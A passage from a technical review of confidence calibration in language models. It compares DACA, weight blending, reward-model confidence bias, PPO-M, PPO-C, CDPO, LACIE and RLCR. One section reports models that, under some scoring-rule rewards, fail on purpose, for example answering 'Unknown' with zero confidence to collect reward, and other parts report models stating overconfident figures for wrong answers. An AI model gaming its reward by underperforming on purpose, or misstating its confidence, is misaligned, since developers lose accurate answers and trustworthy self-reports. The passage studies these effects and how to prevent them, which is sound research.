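ATS was better in all nine cases, often by a wide margin. It also had the better Brier score in eight of them, the exception being Llama 2 13B on TriviaQA, where a single temperature scored 0.185 and ATS 0.200. For Llama 2 7B on MMLU, training the added layer with plain cross-entropy gave an ECE of 0.226, compared with 0.149 for label smoothing and 0.125 for the selective loss. Most of the benefit therefore depended on a loss that lowers confidence. How much it lowers confidence depends on α, which Xie, Chen and colleagues varied while checking results on MMLU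 and TriviaQA. A developer with a different model would need some labelled questions to set α.

### A temperature without labels

Luo and colleagues use the pretrained version of the model in place of labels. The simplest form of this method is to choose the temperature at which the tuned model's probabilities best match the pretrained model's on unlabelled questions. This makes the tuned model underconfident, because the two models sometimes give different answers.

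Suppose the tuned model gives Sydney 91% as the capital of Australia and each of three other cities 3%, while the pretrained model gives Sydney 20%. No temperature can bring the tuned model's first choice below 25%, so the closest match to 20% is an infinitely high temperature, which gives every city 25%. A few such questions can make the fitted temperature far too high. The pretrained model's probabilities are also the wrong target in general, because post-training may have improved the tuned model's answers.

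Disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA) fits the temperature only on questions where the pretrained and preference-tuned models choose the same option. On these questions the models are either both right or both wrong, so the pretrained model's confidence is a sensible target. The fitted temperature is still used for all questions, including the ones DACA left out, which are probably harder.

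On the 57 subjects of MMLU, DACA lowered average ECE from 0.237 to 0.086 for Gemma 3 12B and from 0.129 to 0.078 for Llama 3 70B. Temperature scaling with labelled data reached 0.097 and 0.084, respectively. DACA also adjusts only the temperature, so it can beat temperature scaling with labels mainly when the labels are few or unrepresentative. Here each subject had its own temperature and only a small validation set, which favours DACA. The pretrained model that guides DACA can come from a different family than the model being calibrated. With Gemma 3 12B as the guide, DACA cut GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions from 0.212 to 0.070.

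Luo and colleagues' results for the Tülu checkpoints are the most informative about preference tuning. On the same medical questions that showed the damage from DPO, one temperature per checkpoint had this effect:

| Checkpoint | ECE before and after DACA | Brier score before and after DACA |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.149 → 0.046 | 0.237 → 0.213 |
| DPO | 0.251 → 0.054 | 0.282 → 0.212 |
| Correctness-reward RL | 0.252 → 0.060 | 0.282 → 0.212 |

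After rescaling, the three checkpoints had nearly the same Brier score. On this test, DPO therefore seems to have sharpened the answer probabilities without destroying the information in them, and rescaling with a single number was enough to reverse the harm. A calibration penalty can add little in such a case.

Results for DACA were more mixed in later comparisons. Tan and colleagues found that it reduced ECE on MMLU to between 0.047 and 0.070 for three assistants. Temperatures they fitted on labelled data gave 0.031 for Llama but 0.226 for Qwen2.5 and 0.171 for Olmo 2, which again suggests that a labelled fit can leave a model badly calibrated. DACA needs fixed answer options, so they could not use it unmodified on free text. Luo and colleagues had already adapted it for free text by having the model judge its own answers as right or wrong.

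On free text, labels made a large difference. On Natural Questions, scoring answers with the pretrained model left an ECE of 0.23 to 0.32, whereas labelled temperature scaling reached 0.05 to 0.13. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested five Qwen3 reasoning models and found that confidence from the pretrained version did poorly compared with the share of sampled answers that agree. *DiCal* (2026), a newer label-free method, still uses labelled temperature scaling as its "supervised oracle", the reference for what labels make possible.

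### Mixing in the pretrained weights

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) blend the weights of a tuned model with those of its pretrained version, which takes no training and no GPU. With 90% of the weight on the tuned model, Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.0% on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, with an ECE of 0.074, compared with 50.7% and 0.198 for the tuned model alone. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a blend with 70% of the weight on the tuned model scored 33.0% with an ECE of 0.065, compared with 29.1% and 0.320.

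Unlike temperature scaling, blending can raise accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, the best blends of the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models scored more than four percentage points higher than the tuned versions. The best proportion varied with the task and was less predictable for small models, but Hu and colleagues found that an equal mix worked well across tests for larger models.

As the pretrained share of the blend grew, the models also lost some of the gains from post-training, following instructions less reliably and producing more toxic text. A developer who wants to keep the assistant exactly as it is, and has a few hundred suitable labelled questions, would do better to fit a temperature first.

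## Calibration inside preference tuning

Temperature scaling and retraining repair a model's calibration after preference tuning. Developers who run the tuning themselves can instead change what it rewards. If the reward model used in RLHF scores confident replies higher, the assistant learns to sound confident whether or not it is right.

### Reward models favour confident replies

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for this bias with RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 prompts, each with a good reply and a worse one. They added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10, then attached a random number to each reply, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. If two copies of a reply differ only in that number, a reward model should favour the high-confidence copy of the good reply and the low-confidence copy of the worse one.

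The table shows how often three models did so. The last column compares a worse reply that has a high figure with a good reply that has a low one. Tülu 2 was trained with DPO, so its probabilities also define a reward.

| Reward model | High figure preferred, good reply | High figure preferred, worse reply | Worse reply preferred, no figures | Worse reply preferred, high figure against low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
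| ArmoRM Llama 3 8B | 97% | 87% | 8% | 59% |
| OpenRLHF Llama 3 8B | 97% | 94% | 17% | 52% |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 60% | 59% | 25% | 36% |

All 15 models in the test favoured high figures on both kinds of reply. Without the instruction that explained the scale, the bias was weaker, and two of the models preferred low figures on the worse replies.

Some replies rated worse in RewardBench are not wrong, such as one that gives sensible advice on detailing a car. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *One Bias After Another* by using questions with known answers. They expressed doubt in words, comparing "The answer is ..." with a version that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five reward models they tested, most of them close to the best available, preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge. When the right answer was hedged, the models'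 accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

Reward models may be biased more against hedging than in favour of emphasis. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), Zhou and others (2024) found that reward models scored plain statements above emphatic ones and gave hedged statements negative scores.

Leng and colleagues also compared two released assistants, one tuned by reinforcement learning and the other by DPO, with their SFT versions. On everyday reasoning questions, the SFT versions' stated confidence varied widely, while the preference-tuned versions' stated confidence was mostly near the top of the scale. A biased reward would produce this pattern, but the comparison alone can't show that the reward caused it.

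### Two corrections to the reward

Leng and colleagues propose two changes to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The first, PPO-M, corrects the reward model before training starts:

1. Take existing preference pairs in which one reply is clearly better.
2. Make two copies of each reply, one with a random high confidence figure and one with a random low figure.
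3. Fine-tune the reward model to prefer the high figure on the better reply and the low figure on the worse one.
4. Run PPO with the corrected reward model, and ask for a confidence figure in some of the prompts.

The loss in step 3 is

−log σ( R(y⁺, high) − R(y⁺, low) ) − log σ( R(y⁻, low) − R(y⁻, high) )

where R is the reward model's score, y⁺ the better reply and y⁻ the worse one. The pairs came from 12 public datasets, with about 2,500 from each. Where the datasets gave scores, Leng and colleagues dropped pairs with similar ones, because two mathematics replies with nearly equal scores often reach the same answer by different routes.

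The correction only partly worked. The share of worse replies on which the OpenRLHF model preferred the high figure fell from 94% to 38%. On good replies, where high figures are appropriate, the share also fell, from 97% to 64%. The corrected model therefore still preferred the wrong figure on more than a third of replies of each kind.

The second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the confidence figure from a reply, scores the rest, and compares that score with a running average:

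reward = r + w · (r − m) · (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the reply without its figure, s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is a weight, set to 2. The running average m moves a tenth of the way towards the latest batch's mean score at each step.

If m is 1, a reply that scores 3 gets a reward of 5 when the model states full confidence and 1 when it states none. A reply that scores −1 gets −3 with full confidence and 1 with none. Stating more confidence therefore raises the reward for above-average replies and lowers it for below-average ones.

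### Results against standard PPO

Leng and colleagues trained SFT versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 20,480 prompts. For PPO-M and PPO-C, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence figure. A control run used the same prompts with the uncorrected reward. Six tests covered grade-school mathematics, everyday reasoning, school science, counting objects, professional exams and common misconceptions. The table gives the ECE followed by the AUROC of stated confidence, averaged over the six tests.

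| Model and style of reply | SFT | Standard PPO | PPO with confidence prompts | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, direct answer | 0.426 / 0.551 | 0.411 / 0.545 | 0.459 / 0.506 | 0.375 / 0.556 | 0.334 / 0.542 |
| Llama, step by step | 0.348 / 0.570 | 0.298 / 0.579 | 0.348 / 0.538 | 0.256 / 0.573 | 0.208 / 0.575 |
| Mistral, direct answer | 0.396 / 0.550 | 0.401 / 0.540 | 0.412 / 0.536 | 0.327 / 0.516 | 0.353 / 0.539 |
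| Mistral, step by step | 0.342 / 0.570 | 0.337 / 0.557 | 0.333 / 0.554 | 0.272 / 0.602 | 0.296 / 0.596 |

Compared with standard PPO, both corrections lowered average ECE by 4 to 9 points in every row, and average accuracy stayed within two points.

ECE rose in only one of the four rows, so these averages don't support Leng and colleagues' claim that standard PPO made calibration worse than it was after SFT. The SFT models were already badly overconfident, and PPO often raised accuracy by more than it raised confidence. The control run is better evidence that a biased reward does harm. When Llama had to state its confidence during training and the reward model scored that statement, ECE was about five points higher than under standard PPO, and AUROC fell towards chance. Mistral showed little of this effect.

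AUROC hardly improved under either correction, except when Mistral reasoned step by step. The models mostly learned to state somewhat lower confidence across the board. Assuming all the calibration error in Llama's direct answers was overconfidence, PPO-C lowered its average confidence from 94% to 82% on everyday reasoning, where 77% of answers were right, and from 99% to 91% on mathematics, where only about a tenth were right.

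The loss of conversational quality was small. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, Llama scored 8.00 after standard PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C. On Arena-Hard it scored 14.6, 14.1 and 13.7. Mistral's MT-Bench scores rose slightly under both methods. However, PPO-C involves a trade-off between conversational quality and calibration. With w at 0.5, Llama's Arena-Hard score was 14.7, but its average ECE on direct answers was 0.410, the same as after standard PPO. Combining both corrections gave worse calibration on direct answers than using either alone.

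Fein and colleagues correct the reward model without retraining it. They take the average difference between its internal activations for hedged and direct answers, then subtract that direction from the activations before the model computes a score. This reduced the penalty on hedging in all five models and left average accuracy on RewardBench 2 at 70.1%.

Correcting numerical or graded confidence was less predictable. Fein and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the confidence label a reward model favoured and whether it had picked the right answer. Removing the directions linked to confidence labels raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model, but the same correction strength cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. A weaker correction avoided that loss, so each reward model needs its own setting. Checking the setting requires labelled answers. Fein and colleagues did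 not train assistants with the corrected rewards.

### The same idea in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, but its training pairs can include confidence scores. Leng and colleagues call this version CDPO. Its loss is the ordinary DPO loss plus w times the PPO-M loss, with R replaced by DPO's implicit reward, β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]. They applied CDPO to models already trained with DPO, and trained a control on the same pairs without the confidence scores. The table again gives average ECE and AUROC over the six tests.

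| Model and style of reply | Original DPO model | More DPO on the same pairs | CDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, direct answer | 0.498 / 0.532 | 0.488 / 0.538 | 0.329 / 0.579 |
| Llama, step by step | 0.348 / 0.577 | 0.348 / 0.580 | 0.258 / 0.628 |
| Mistral, direct answer | 0.395 / 0.553 | 0.325 / 0.541 | 0.264 / 0.609 |
| Mistral, step by step | 0.329 / 0.564 | 0.241 / 0.609 | 0.184 / 0.657 |

These results are stronger than those for PPO because AUROC rose in every row. In the control, further DPO on the new pairs without confidence figures produced more than half of Mistral's improvement in ECE, whereas almost all of Llama's came from the figures. Average accuracy stayed within two points of the original models'. Arena-Hard scores rose from 13.4 to 15.9 for Mistral and fell from 15.9 to 14.7 for Llama.

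### Training for a listener

Models also express confidence through tone and detail. An invented memory of seeing a film at the cinema can make a wrong answer sound reliable, even if the answer gives no confidence figure. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) therefore builds preference pairs based on how a whole reply affects a listener.

They drew ten replies from Mistral 7B to each of 10,000 trivia questions and checked the answers against the answer key. A second copy of Mistral acted as the listener. Before it saw a reply, a program deleted the answer itself, so the listener had to judge by the phrasing. The listener accepted the reply if its probability of acceptance exceeded 0.66, the median. The preference order was:

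- best: a right answer that the listener accepts, or a wrong answer that it rejects
- next: a right answer that it rejects
- worst: a wrong answer that it accepts

About 14,000 pairs for DPO came from comparing replies to the same question. A control used pairs that simply favoured right answers over wrong ones. The next table gives AUROC, then ECE, on 1,000 new trivia questions, using the probability that the listener accepts an answer as the confidence. This ECE weights every bin equally and leaves out questions the model declined to answer, so it isn't comparable with the ECE values above.

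| Model | Before training | Correctness only | LACIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, pretrained | 0.54 / 0.15 | 0.58 / 0.16 | 0.74 / 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B, assistant | 0.63 / 0.23 | 0.57 / 0.21 | 0.79 / 0.09 |
| Llama 3 8B, pretrained | 0.57 / 0.19 | 0.63 / 0.24 | 0.72 / 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B, assistant | 0.59 / 0.23 | 0.71 / 0.11 | 0.72 / 0.12 |
| Llama 3 70B, pretrained | 0.53 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.21 | 0.80 / 0.14 |
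| Llama 3 70B, assistant | 0.61 / 0.21 | 0.58 / 0.15 | 0.70 / 0.15 |

LACIE gave the best AUROC in all six cases, but for the 8B Llama assistant the control was almost as good. The trained models also declined to answer more often, even though the training replies contained no refusals. For the pretrained Mistral, the refusal rate rose from 1% to 25%, mostly on questions the original model tended to get wrong.

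The human test used pretrained Mistral before and after LACIE. Five people played a trivia game in which a teammate supplied the answers, and the analysis excluded questions they could answer themselves. They accepted 32 of 42 wrong answers before training and 17 of 41 after it. Acceptance of right answers barely changed, from 31 of 37 to 30 of 37. This is valuable evidence because few studies of calibration measure what users do with a model's answers. But the test was small, and without the correctness-only control it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the listener.

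Some of the change carried over to TruthfulQA, where the share of truthful answers rose from 27% to 55%, compared with 39% for the control. The share of informative answers fell from 99% to 90%. The trained model could also be rude when its stated confidence was high. It gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." with 100% confidence when asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

### Cal-DPO and other uses of "calibrated"

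Despite its name, Cal-DPO does not match confidence to accuracy. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, address a different fault in DPO, whose loss depends only on the gap between two replies. The gap can widen while the probability of the preferred reply falls, as long as that of the rejected reply falls faster. Cal-DPO adds two terms that fix the scale:

( log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − 1/(2β) )² + ( log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] + 1/(2β) )²

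With β = 0.1, the targets make the preferred reply about 148 times as probable as it was under the reference model, and the rejected reply about 148 times less probable. The targets are the same whether the preferred reply is right or wrong. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues distinguish this from calibrating confidence. The added terms are not meant to prevent overconfidence, but they might prevent some by stopping the gap from growing without limit.

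*RewardUQ* (2026) uses "calibration" in yet another sense. It studies reward models that put upper and lower bounds on their scores, and examines whether their predicted preference probabilities match how often people prefer each reply. A reward model could be perfectly calibrated in this sense and still correctly predict that people prefer confident wrong answers.

### What correctness labels add

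PPO-M, PPO-C and CDPO need no answer key, so they work on ordinary preference data. They assume that a preferred or high-scoring reply warrants high confidence. But both replies to a hard question may be wrong, and the model still learns to state high confidence in the better-written one. PPO-C has a similar flaw, since a score above the running average is only weak evidence that an answer is correct.

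LACIE uses an answer key and has larger gains in AUROC, but the comparison is only suggestive because LACIE trained and tested on the same kind of trivia question and measured confidence through a listener. ConfTuner, which uses correctness labels without comparing pairs, did better than LACIE in Li and colleagues' tests.

Accurate labels alone do not ensure calibration if training still compares pairs. Suppose a model is right on 60% of a group of questions it can't distinguish, and perfect labels favour "high confidence" on those 60% and "low confidence" on the rest. The fitted reward for "high" exceeds that for "low" by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the reference model chooses each phrase half the time and β is 0.1, the tuned model outputs "high" 98% of the time. The same sharpening affects answer probabilities. PPO-C also favours extremes because its reward is linear in stated confidence.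 The expected reward is highest at 10 if the expected score is above average and at 0 if it is below average.

Xie, Liu and Yao's DPO run fits this explanation. Its pairs included judgements of whether an answer was right, and the correct judgement was always preferred, so the model had accurate labels for the same confidence they later measured. It was still much less well calibrated than the copy trained with SFT on the same data. Preference tuning with a corrected reward can therefore harm calibration less than standard preference tuning, but the evidence so far doesn't show that it produces reliable confidence figures.

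*Direct Confidence Alignment* (2025) uses DPO to match a model's stated confidence to its answer probability, so it needs no labels. This can make the two agree, but if preference tuning has already pushed the answer probability too high, the stated confidence will be too high as well.

Another option is to add a penalty to the RLHF reward. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes −|p − y|, where p is the probability of the chosen answer and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. This penalizes absolute error, which encourages overconfidence. Squared error would fix this but would still require y, which is usually unknown for open-ended replies. The paper suggests replacing y with agreement among repeated samples or among several models. Agreement among repeated samples would often be misleading, because assistants tend to repeat their confident errors.

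## Scoring-rule rewards in reinforcement learning

Unlike most preference tuning, reinforcement learning with correctness rewards always has an answer key. Training normally uses this key only to mark answers, but can also use it to score the model's stated confidence, without extra labels.

### Correctness minus a Brier penalty

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about a question, gives its answer, analyses where it might be wrong and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

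y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer earns 1 at full confidence, 0.75 at 50% and 0 at zero confidence. A wrong answer earns −1, −0.25 and 0 at the same three levels.

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The last term is zero when q equals p, so a model whose stated confidence matches its chance of being right earns p² on average. An answer with a 30% chance of being right earns an average of 0.09 if the model states 30% and −0.27 if it states 90%. Under the ordinary correctness reward, it would average 0.3 in both cases.

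The average reward, p², rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove both parts of this result, which means that the same behavior optimizes both accuracy and calibration. However, the incentive to improve accuracy is stronger when the model is already likely to be right. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the average reward, whereas raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17.

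### Results against correctness-reward training

Damani and colleagues trained the pretrained version of Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of source text. They removed both relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and one from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They trained a control model the same way but rewarded it only for correctness, and asked it to state its confidence only at test time.

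Three other versions added confidence estimates to the control without changing its answers. Two used a second 7B model, trained as a classifier to predict whether the control's answers were right. The third used a probe, a single linear layer applied to the control's internal activations. The tests were 1,000 HotpotQA questions with all the relevant paragraphs, and six other sets covering trivia, obscure facts, mathematics, everyday reasoning and graduate-level science.

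| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| + classifier, cross-entropy | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| + classifier, squared error | 63.0% | 0.09 | 0.65 | 53.9% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| + probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
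| + answer probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR cut ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and lost less than one point of accuracy. The control was easy to beat on calibration, because a model with 63% accuracy that always stated 100% confidence would also have an ECE of 0.37. The Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model with 62% accuracy that stated 62% confidence on every question would get about 0.24. More than four fifths of the improvement could have come from lowering confidence to the average accuracy.

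The cross-entropy classifier was nearly as good as RLCR on HotpotQA, but it required training and running a second large model. The control's own answer probability ranked its answers better than RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.72, but its ECE was poor. Temperature scaling might have corrected much of that, but Damani and colleagues did not include it in the comparison.

RLCR's advantage is clearer on the other six datasets, where its AUROC was 0.68 and no other method exceeded 0.60. Rescaling confidence scores could not eliminate that difference, because it leaves the ranking of answers by confidence almost unchanged. RLCR's calibration error was still large, with an average ECE of 0.21.

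On mathematics, RLCR had less of an advantage over the classifiers. After training on 15,000 problems, the control had an accuracy of 72.9% and an ECE of 0.26 on three mathematics tests, compared with 72.7% and 0.10 for RLCR. Both classifiers also had an ECE of 0.10, and their AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.67 for RLCR. On five test sets from other subjects, RLCR's ECE was 0.25, compared with 0.49 for the control and 0.27 for the better classifier.

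Models trained with RLCR often wrote generic analyses of their mathematics answers, so Damani and colleagues added a short round of SFT before RLCR, using 500 analyses written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. This raised AUROC on mathematics to 0.78 but lowered accuracy in other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a one-sentence warning against this to the prompt brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

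The improvement in calibration came mainly from the reward, not the written analysis. When the HotpotQA model skipped the analysis, its replies shrank from 249 tokens to 113 and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the control to write an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The trained model's confidence was also more coherent. Its stated confidence in competing answers to the same question added up to close to 100% on HotpotQA. The totals exceeded 100% on less familiar questions, though by less than the control's. Weighting votes among the model's own samples by stated confidence was also more accurate than a plain majority vote.

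All these gains are relative to reinforcement learning with a correctness reward, not RLHF. The main experiments started from a pretrained model and included no preference tuning, so they cannot show whether a model trained with RLCR is better calibrated than a preference-tuned assistant.

A smaller experiment with Olmo 2 7B comes closer, because it started from the released assistant, whose post-training included preference tuning. On the six other sets, RLCR lowered the assistant's ECE from 0.48 to 0.20, raised its AUROC from 0.56 to 0.65, and slightly improved accuracy. The correctness reward alone left ECE at 0.48. This suggests that RLCR can improve the calibration of an overconfident assistant, but the experiment didn't compare it with fitting a temperature or with ordinary fine-tuning on the same labels.

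The size of the gain also depends on the model. With Qwen3 8B, RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA was still 0.23, compared with 0.36 for the correctness reward.

### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

RLCR's shared optimum depends on how much the Brier penalty counts. If the penalty has weight k, an honest model earns

p − k · p(1 − p)

on average. A model can also give an answer it knows to be wrong and state zero confidence, which always earns exactly 0. The table shows the average reward for an honest attempt under four rewards. The third replaces the squared error with the log score, which adds ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one.

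| Chance of being right | Correctness − Brier | Correctness − 2 × Brier | Correctness + log score | Brier penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 | −0.09 |

The model earns more reward by failing on purpose when its chance of being right is below 50% with the doubled penalty, or below about 65% with the log score. With the Brier penalty alone, an honest attempt never earns more than a deliberate failure.

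In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (July 2026), Tan, Lin and colleagues worked out which rewards avoid the problem. They considered any pair of functions that set the rewards for right and wrong answers at confidence q. A pair that forms a proper scoring rule avoids the problem if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is close to zero.

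RLCR only just meets this condition, because right and wrong answers both get a reward of 0 at zero confidence. Doubling the penalty breaks the condition, since a right answer at zero confidence then gets −1 while a wrong one still gets 0. The log score also fails, because its term for a right answer, ln q, falls towards minus infinity as the confidence q approaches zero.

Kalai and colleagues proposed a marking rule that deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer at a confidence threshold of t. This rule leads to the same family of rewards. Stating 70% confidence amounts to answering under every threshold below 70% and declining under every higher one. Tan, Lin and colleagues prove that adding up the marks over all thresholds, with any non-negative weights, gives a reward that never favours deliberate failure. Weights of 2(1 − t) give exactly RLCR's reward.

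They then trained Qwen2.5 3B with these rewards on mathematics and on HotpotQA questions with two source passages removed at random. The questions were harder when the missing passages were relevant. The table shows the accuracy of the trained models.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Altered HotpotQA, easy | Altered HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
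| Correctness − Brier | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + log score | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On the altered HotpotQA questions, doubling the penalty cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This matches the reward formula, under which failing scores better than trying only when the model is likely to be wrong anyway. Late in training, some replies were just "Unknown" with zero confidence. A developer who looked only at calibration could miss the drop in accuracy, because a model that is always wrong and always states zero confidence has an expected calibration error of zero.

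The incentive to fail does not always take effect. The doubled penalty wiped out accuracy on DeepMath but hardly changed it on BigMath, even though most hard BigMath answers were wrong. The runs probably differed in whether the model failed on purpose often enough for the reward to reinforce it. Tan, Lin and colleagues leave the exact conditions to future work.

The log score was similarly unpredictable in the experiments of Damani and colleagues. In one small task, the model was given up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one. With the log score, it learned to give an invalid option with zero confidence every time. With the Brier penalty, it kept choosing valid options and was right 34% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the log-score model did not collapse and reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for RLCR.

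Giving the log score less weight also reduces the incentive to fail. Tan, Lin and colleagues multiplied the score by about 0.19, which leaves that incentive only when confidence is below 0.5%. Accuracy on the hard altered HotpotQA questions was then 20.9%, almost the same as with the correctness reward.

A reward that never scores a wrong answer above a right one can still push confidence in one direction. RLCR penalises overconfidence and underconfidence equally. Another reward in the study gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. If the true chance of being right is 70%, stating 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.13 compared with an honest report, while stating 50% lowers it by only 0.05. In the experiments, rewards that penalised overconfidence more heavily generally produced less overconfident models. The q + ln(1 − q) reward also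 lowered accuracy on hard DeepMath problems to 29.2%, so meeting the theoretical conditions does not guarantee that training will go well.

The relative weights also matter when a model gives several answers at once. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended RLCR to sets of answers, each with its own confidence. The model gets 1 point for every right answer in the set and loses the average of the squared errors in its confidences, so with three answers each error counts a third as much as in RLCR. This keeps the reward well within the safe range. On a set of medical cases with several plausible diagnoses, the sets included more of the correct diagnoses than three separate samples from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. But the first diagnosis listed was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

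### Scoring the confidence separately

*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) applies reinforcement learning only to the confidence a model reports in an answer it has already generated, so the model cannot gain by answering wrongly on purpose. The model is given the question and its answer, outputs a confidence q, and receives a reward of ln q if the answer is right or ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the average reward is −0.61 if the model reports 30% and −1.64 if it reports 90%.

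*Rewarding Doubt* proves that its log-score reward is highest on average when the model states its true confidence, as with any proper scoring rule. According to Damani and colleagues, the method clips the log score, which otherwise has no lower limit.

Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for correctness and trained it further with a Brier penalty. Accuracy fell to zero when they applied the penalty to the whole reply, but stayed at 62.0% when they applied it only to the analysis and the stated confidence. In the second case, ECE on HotpotQA was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, and the Brier score of 0.24 was no better than stating 62% confidence on every question. RLCR, which trained answers and confidence together, produced confidence scores that distinguished correct from incorrect answers far better.

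Training only the model's confidence preserved accuracy but did little to help it distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues offer two untested explanations: a model already trained on correctness may be a poor starting point, and learning to answer and to estimate confidence together may help.

### A shared optimum and conflicting gradients

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* seems to contradict the theorem behind RLCR. It argues that when a model is overconfident, the gradient that raises accuracy conflicts with the gradient that improves calibration. The proof considers a model that makes many attempts at a question, each with a confidence level, and assumes that the more confident attempts are more often right.

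Suppose half of a model's attempts are right, each with 95% confidence, and half are wrong, each with 80% confidence. Accuracy is 50% and average confidence is 87.5%. If training lowers average confidence by making the less confident attempts more frequent, it also makes wrong answers more frequent.

Both results can hold because they apply to different points in training. RLCR's theorem describes the best possible model, which keeps the right attempt and states a suitable confidence. The gradient argument describes one update to a model still far from that optimum. The same weights produce the answer and the confidence, so an update that lowers confidence can also change the answer.

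The gradient argument is also limited in scope because its proof keeps the accuracy target fixed while confidence changes. In the example, moving 10 percentage points of probability from the wrong attempt to the right one would raise accuracy by 10 points but average confidence by only 1.5. The gap between them would shrink, so accuracy and calibration would improve together.

RLCR scores each answer against its own result, so its reward accounts for changes in accuracy. At a stated confidence of q, a right answer receives 2q more reward than a wrong one. This difference is 1.8 at 90% confidence, which is larger than under the correctness reward, but only 0.2 at 10% confidence. RLCR may therefore reduce accuracy on hard questions, where the model has learned to state low confidence and a right answer adds little reward. Standard GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of answers, which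 could offset some of this effect.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* proposes Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), which gives different parts of a reply different rewards:

1. The model answers each question several times and states its confidence after each answer.
2. The tokens of the reasoning and the answer receive only the correctness reward.
3. The tokens of the stated confidence receive minus the absolute difference between that confidence and a target.
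4. The target is a weighted average of the hit rate on the question and the result of the individual answer.

DCPO's proof of calibration assumes a proper scoring rule, but its reward uses absolute error. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time, cannot tell which answers are right, and has a target confidence that weights its overall accuracy and the answer's correctness equally. The target is then 0.8 after a right answer and 0.3 after a wrong one. The model minimises its average absolute error by stating 80% confidence every time, so the reward favours overconfidence in this case. Stating 60% would minimise the average squared error.

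The next table compares the methods on Qwen3 8B, trained on mathematics problems with eight answers per question. The five tests include the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a hard competition exam.

| Training and measure of confidence | Accuracy, five tests | ECE, five tests | Accuracy, AIME 2024 | ECE, AIME 2024 | AUROC, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward, answer probability | 60.4% | 0.248 | 42.5% | 0.370 | 0.736 |
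| Correctness reward, stated | 57.4% | 0.372 | 40.0% | 0.515 | 0.556 |
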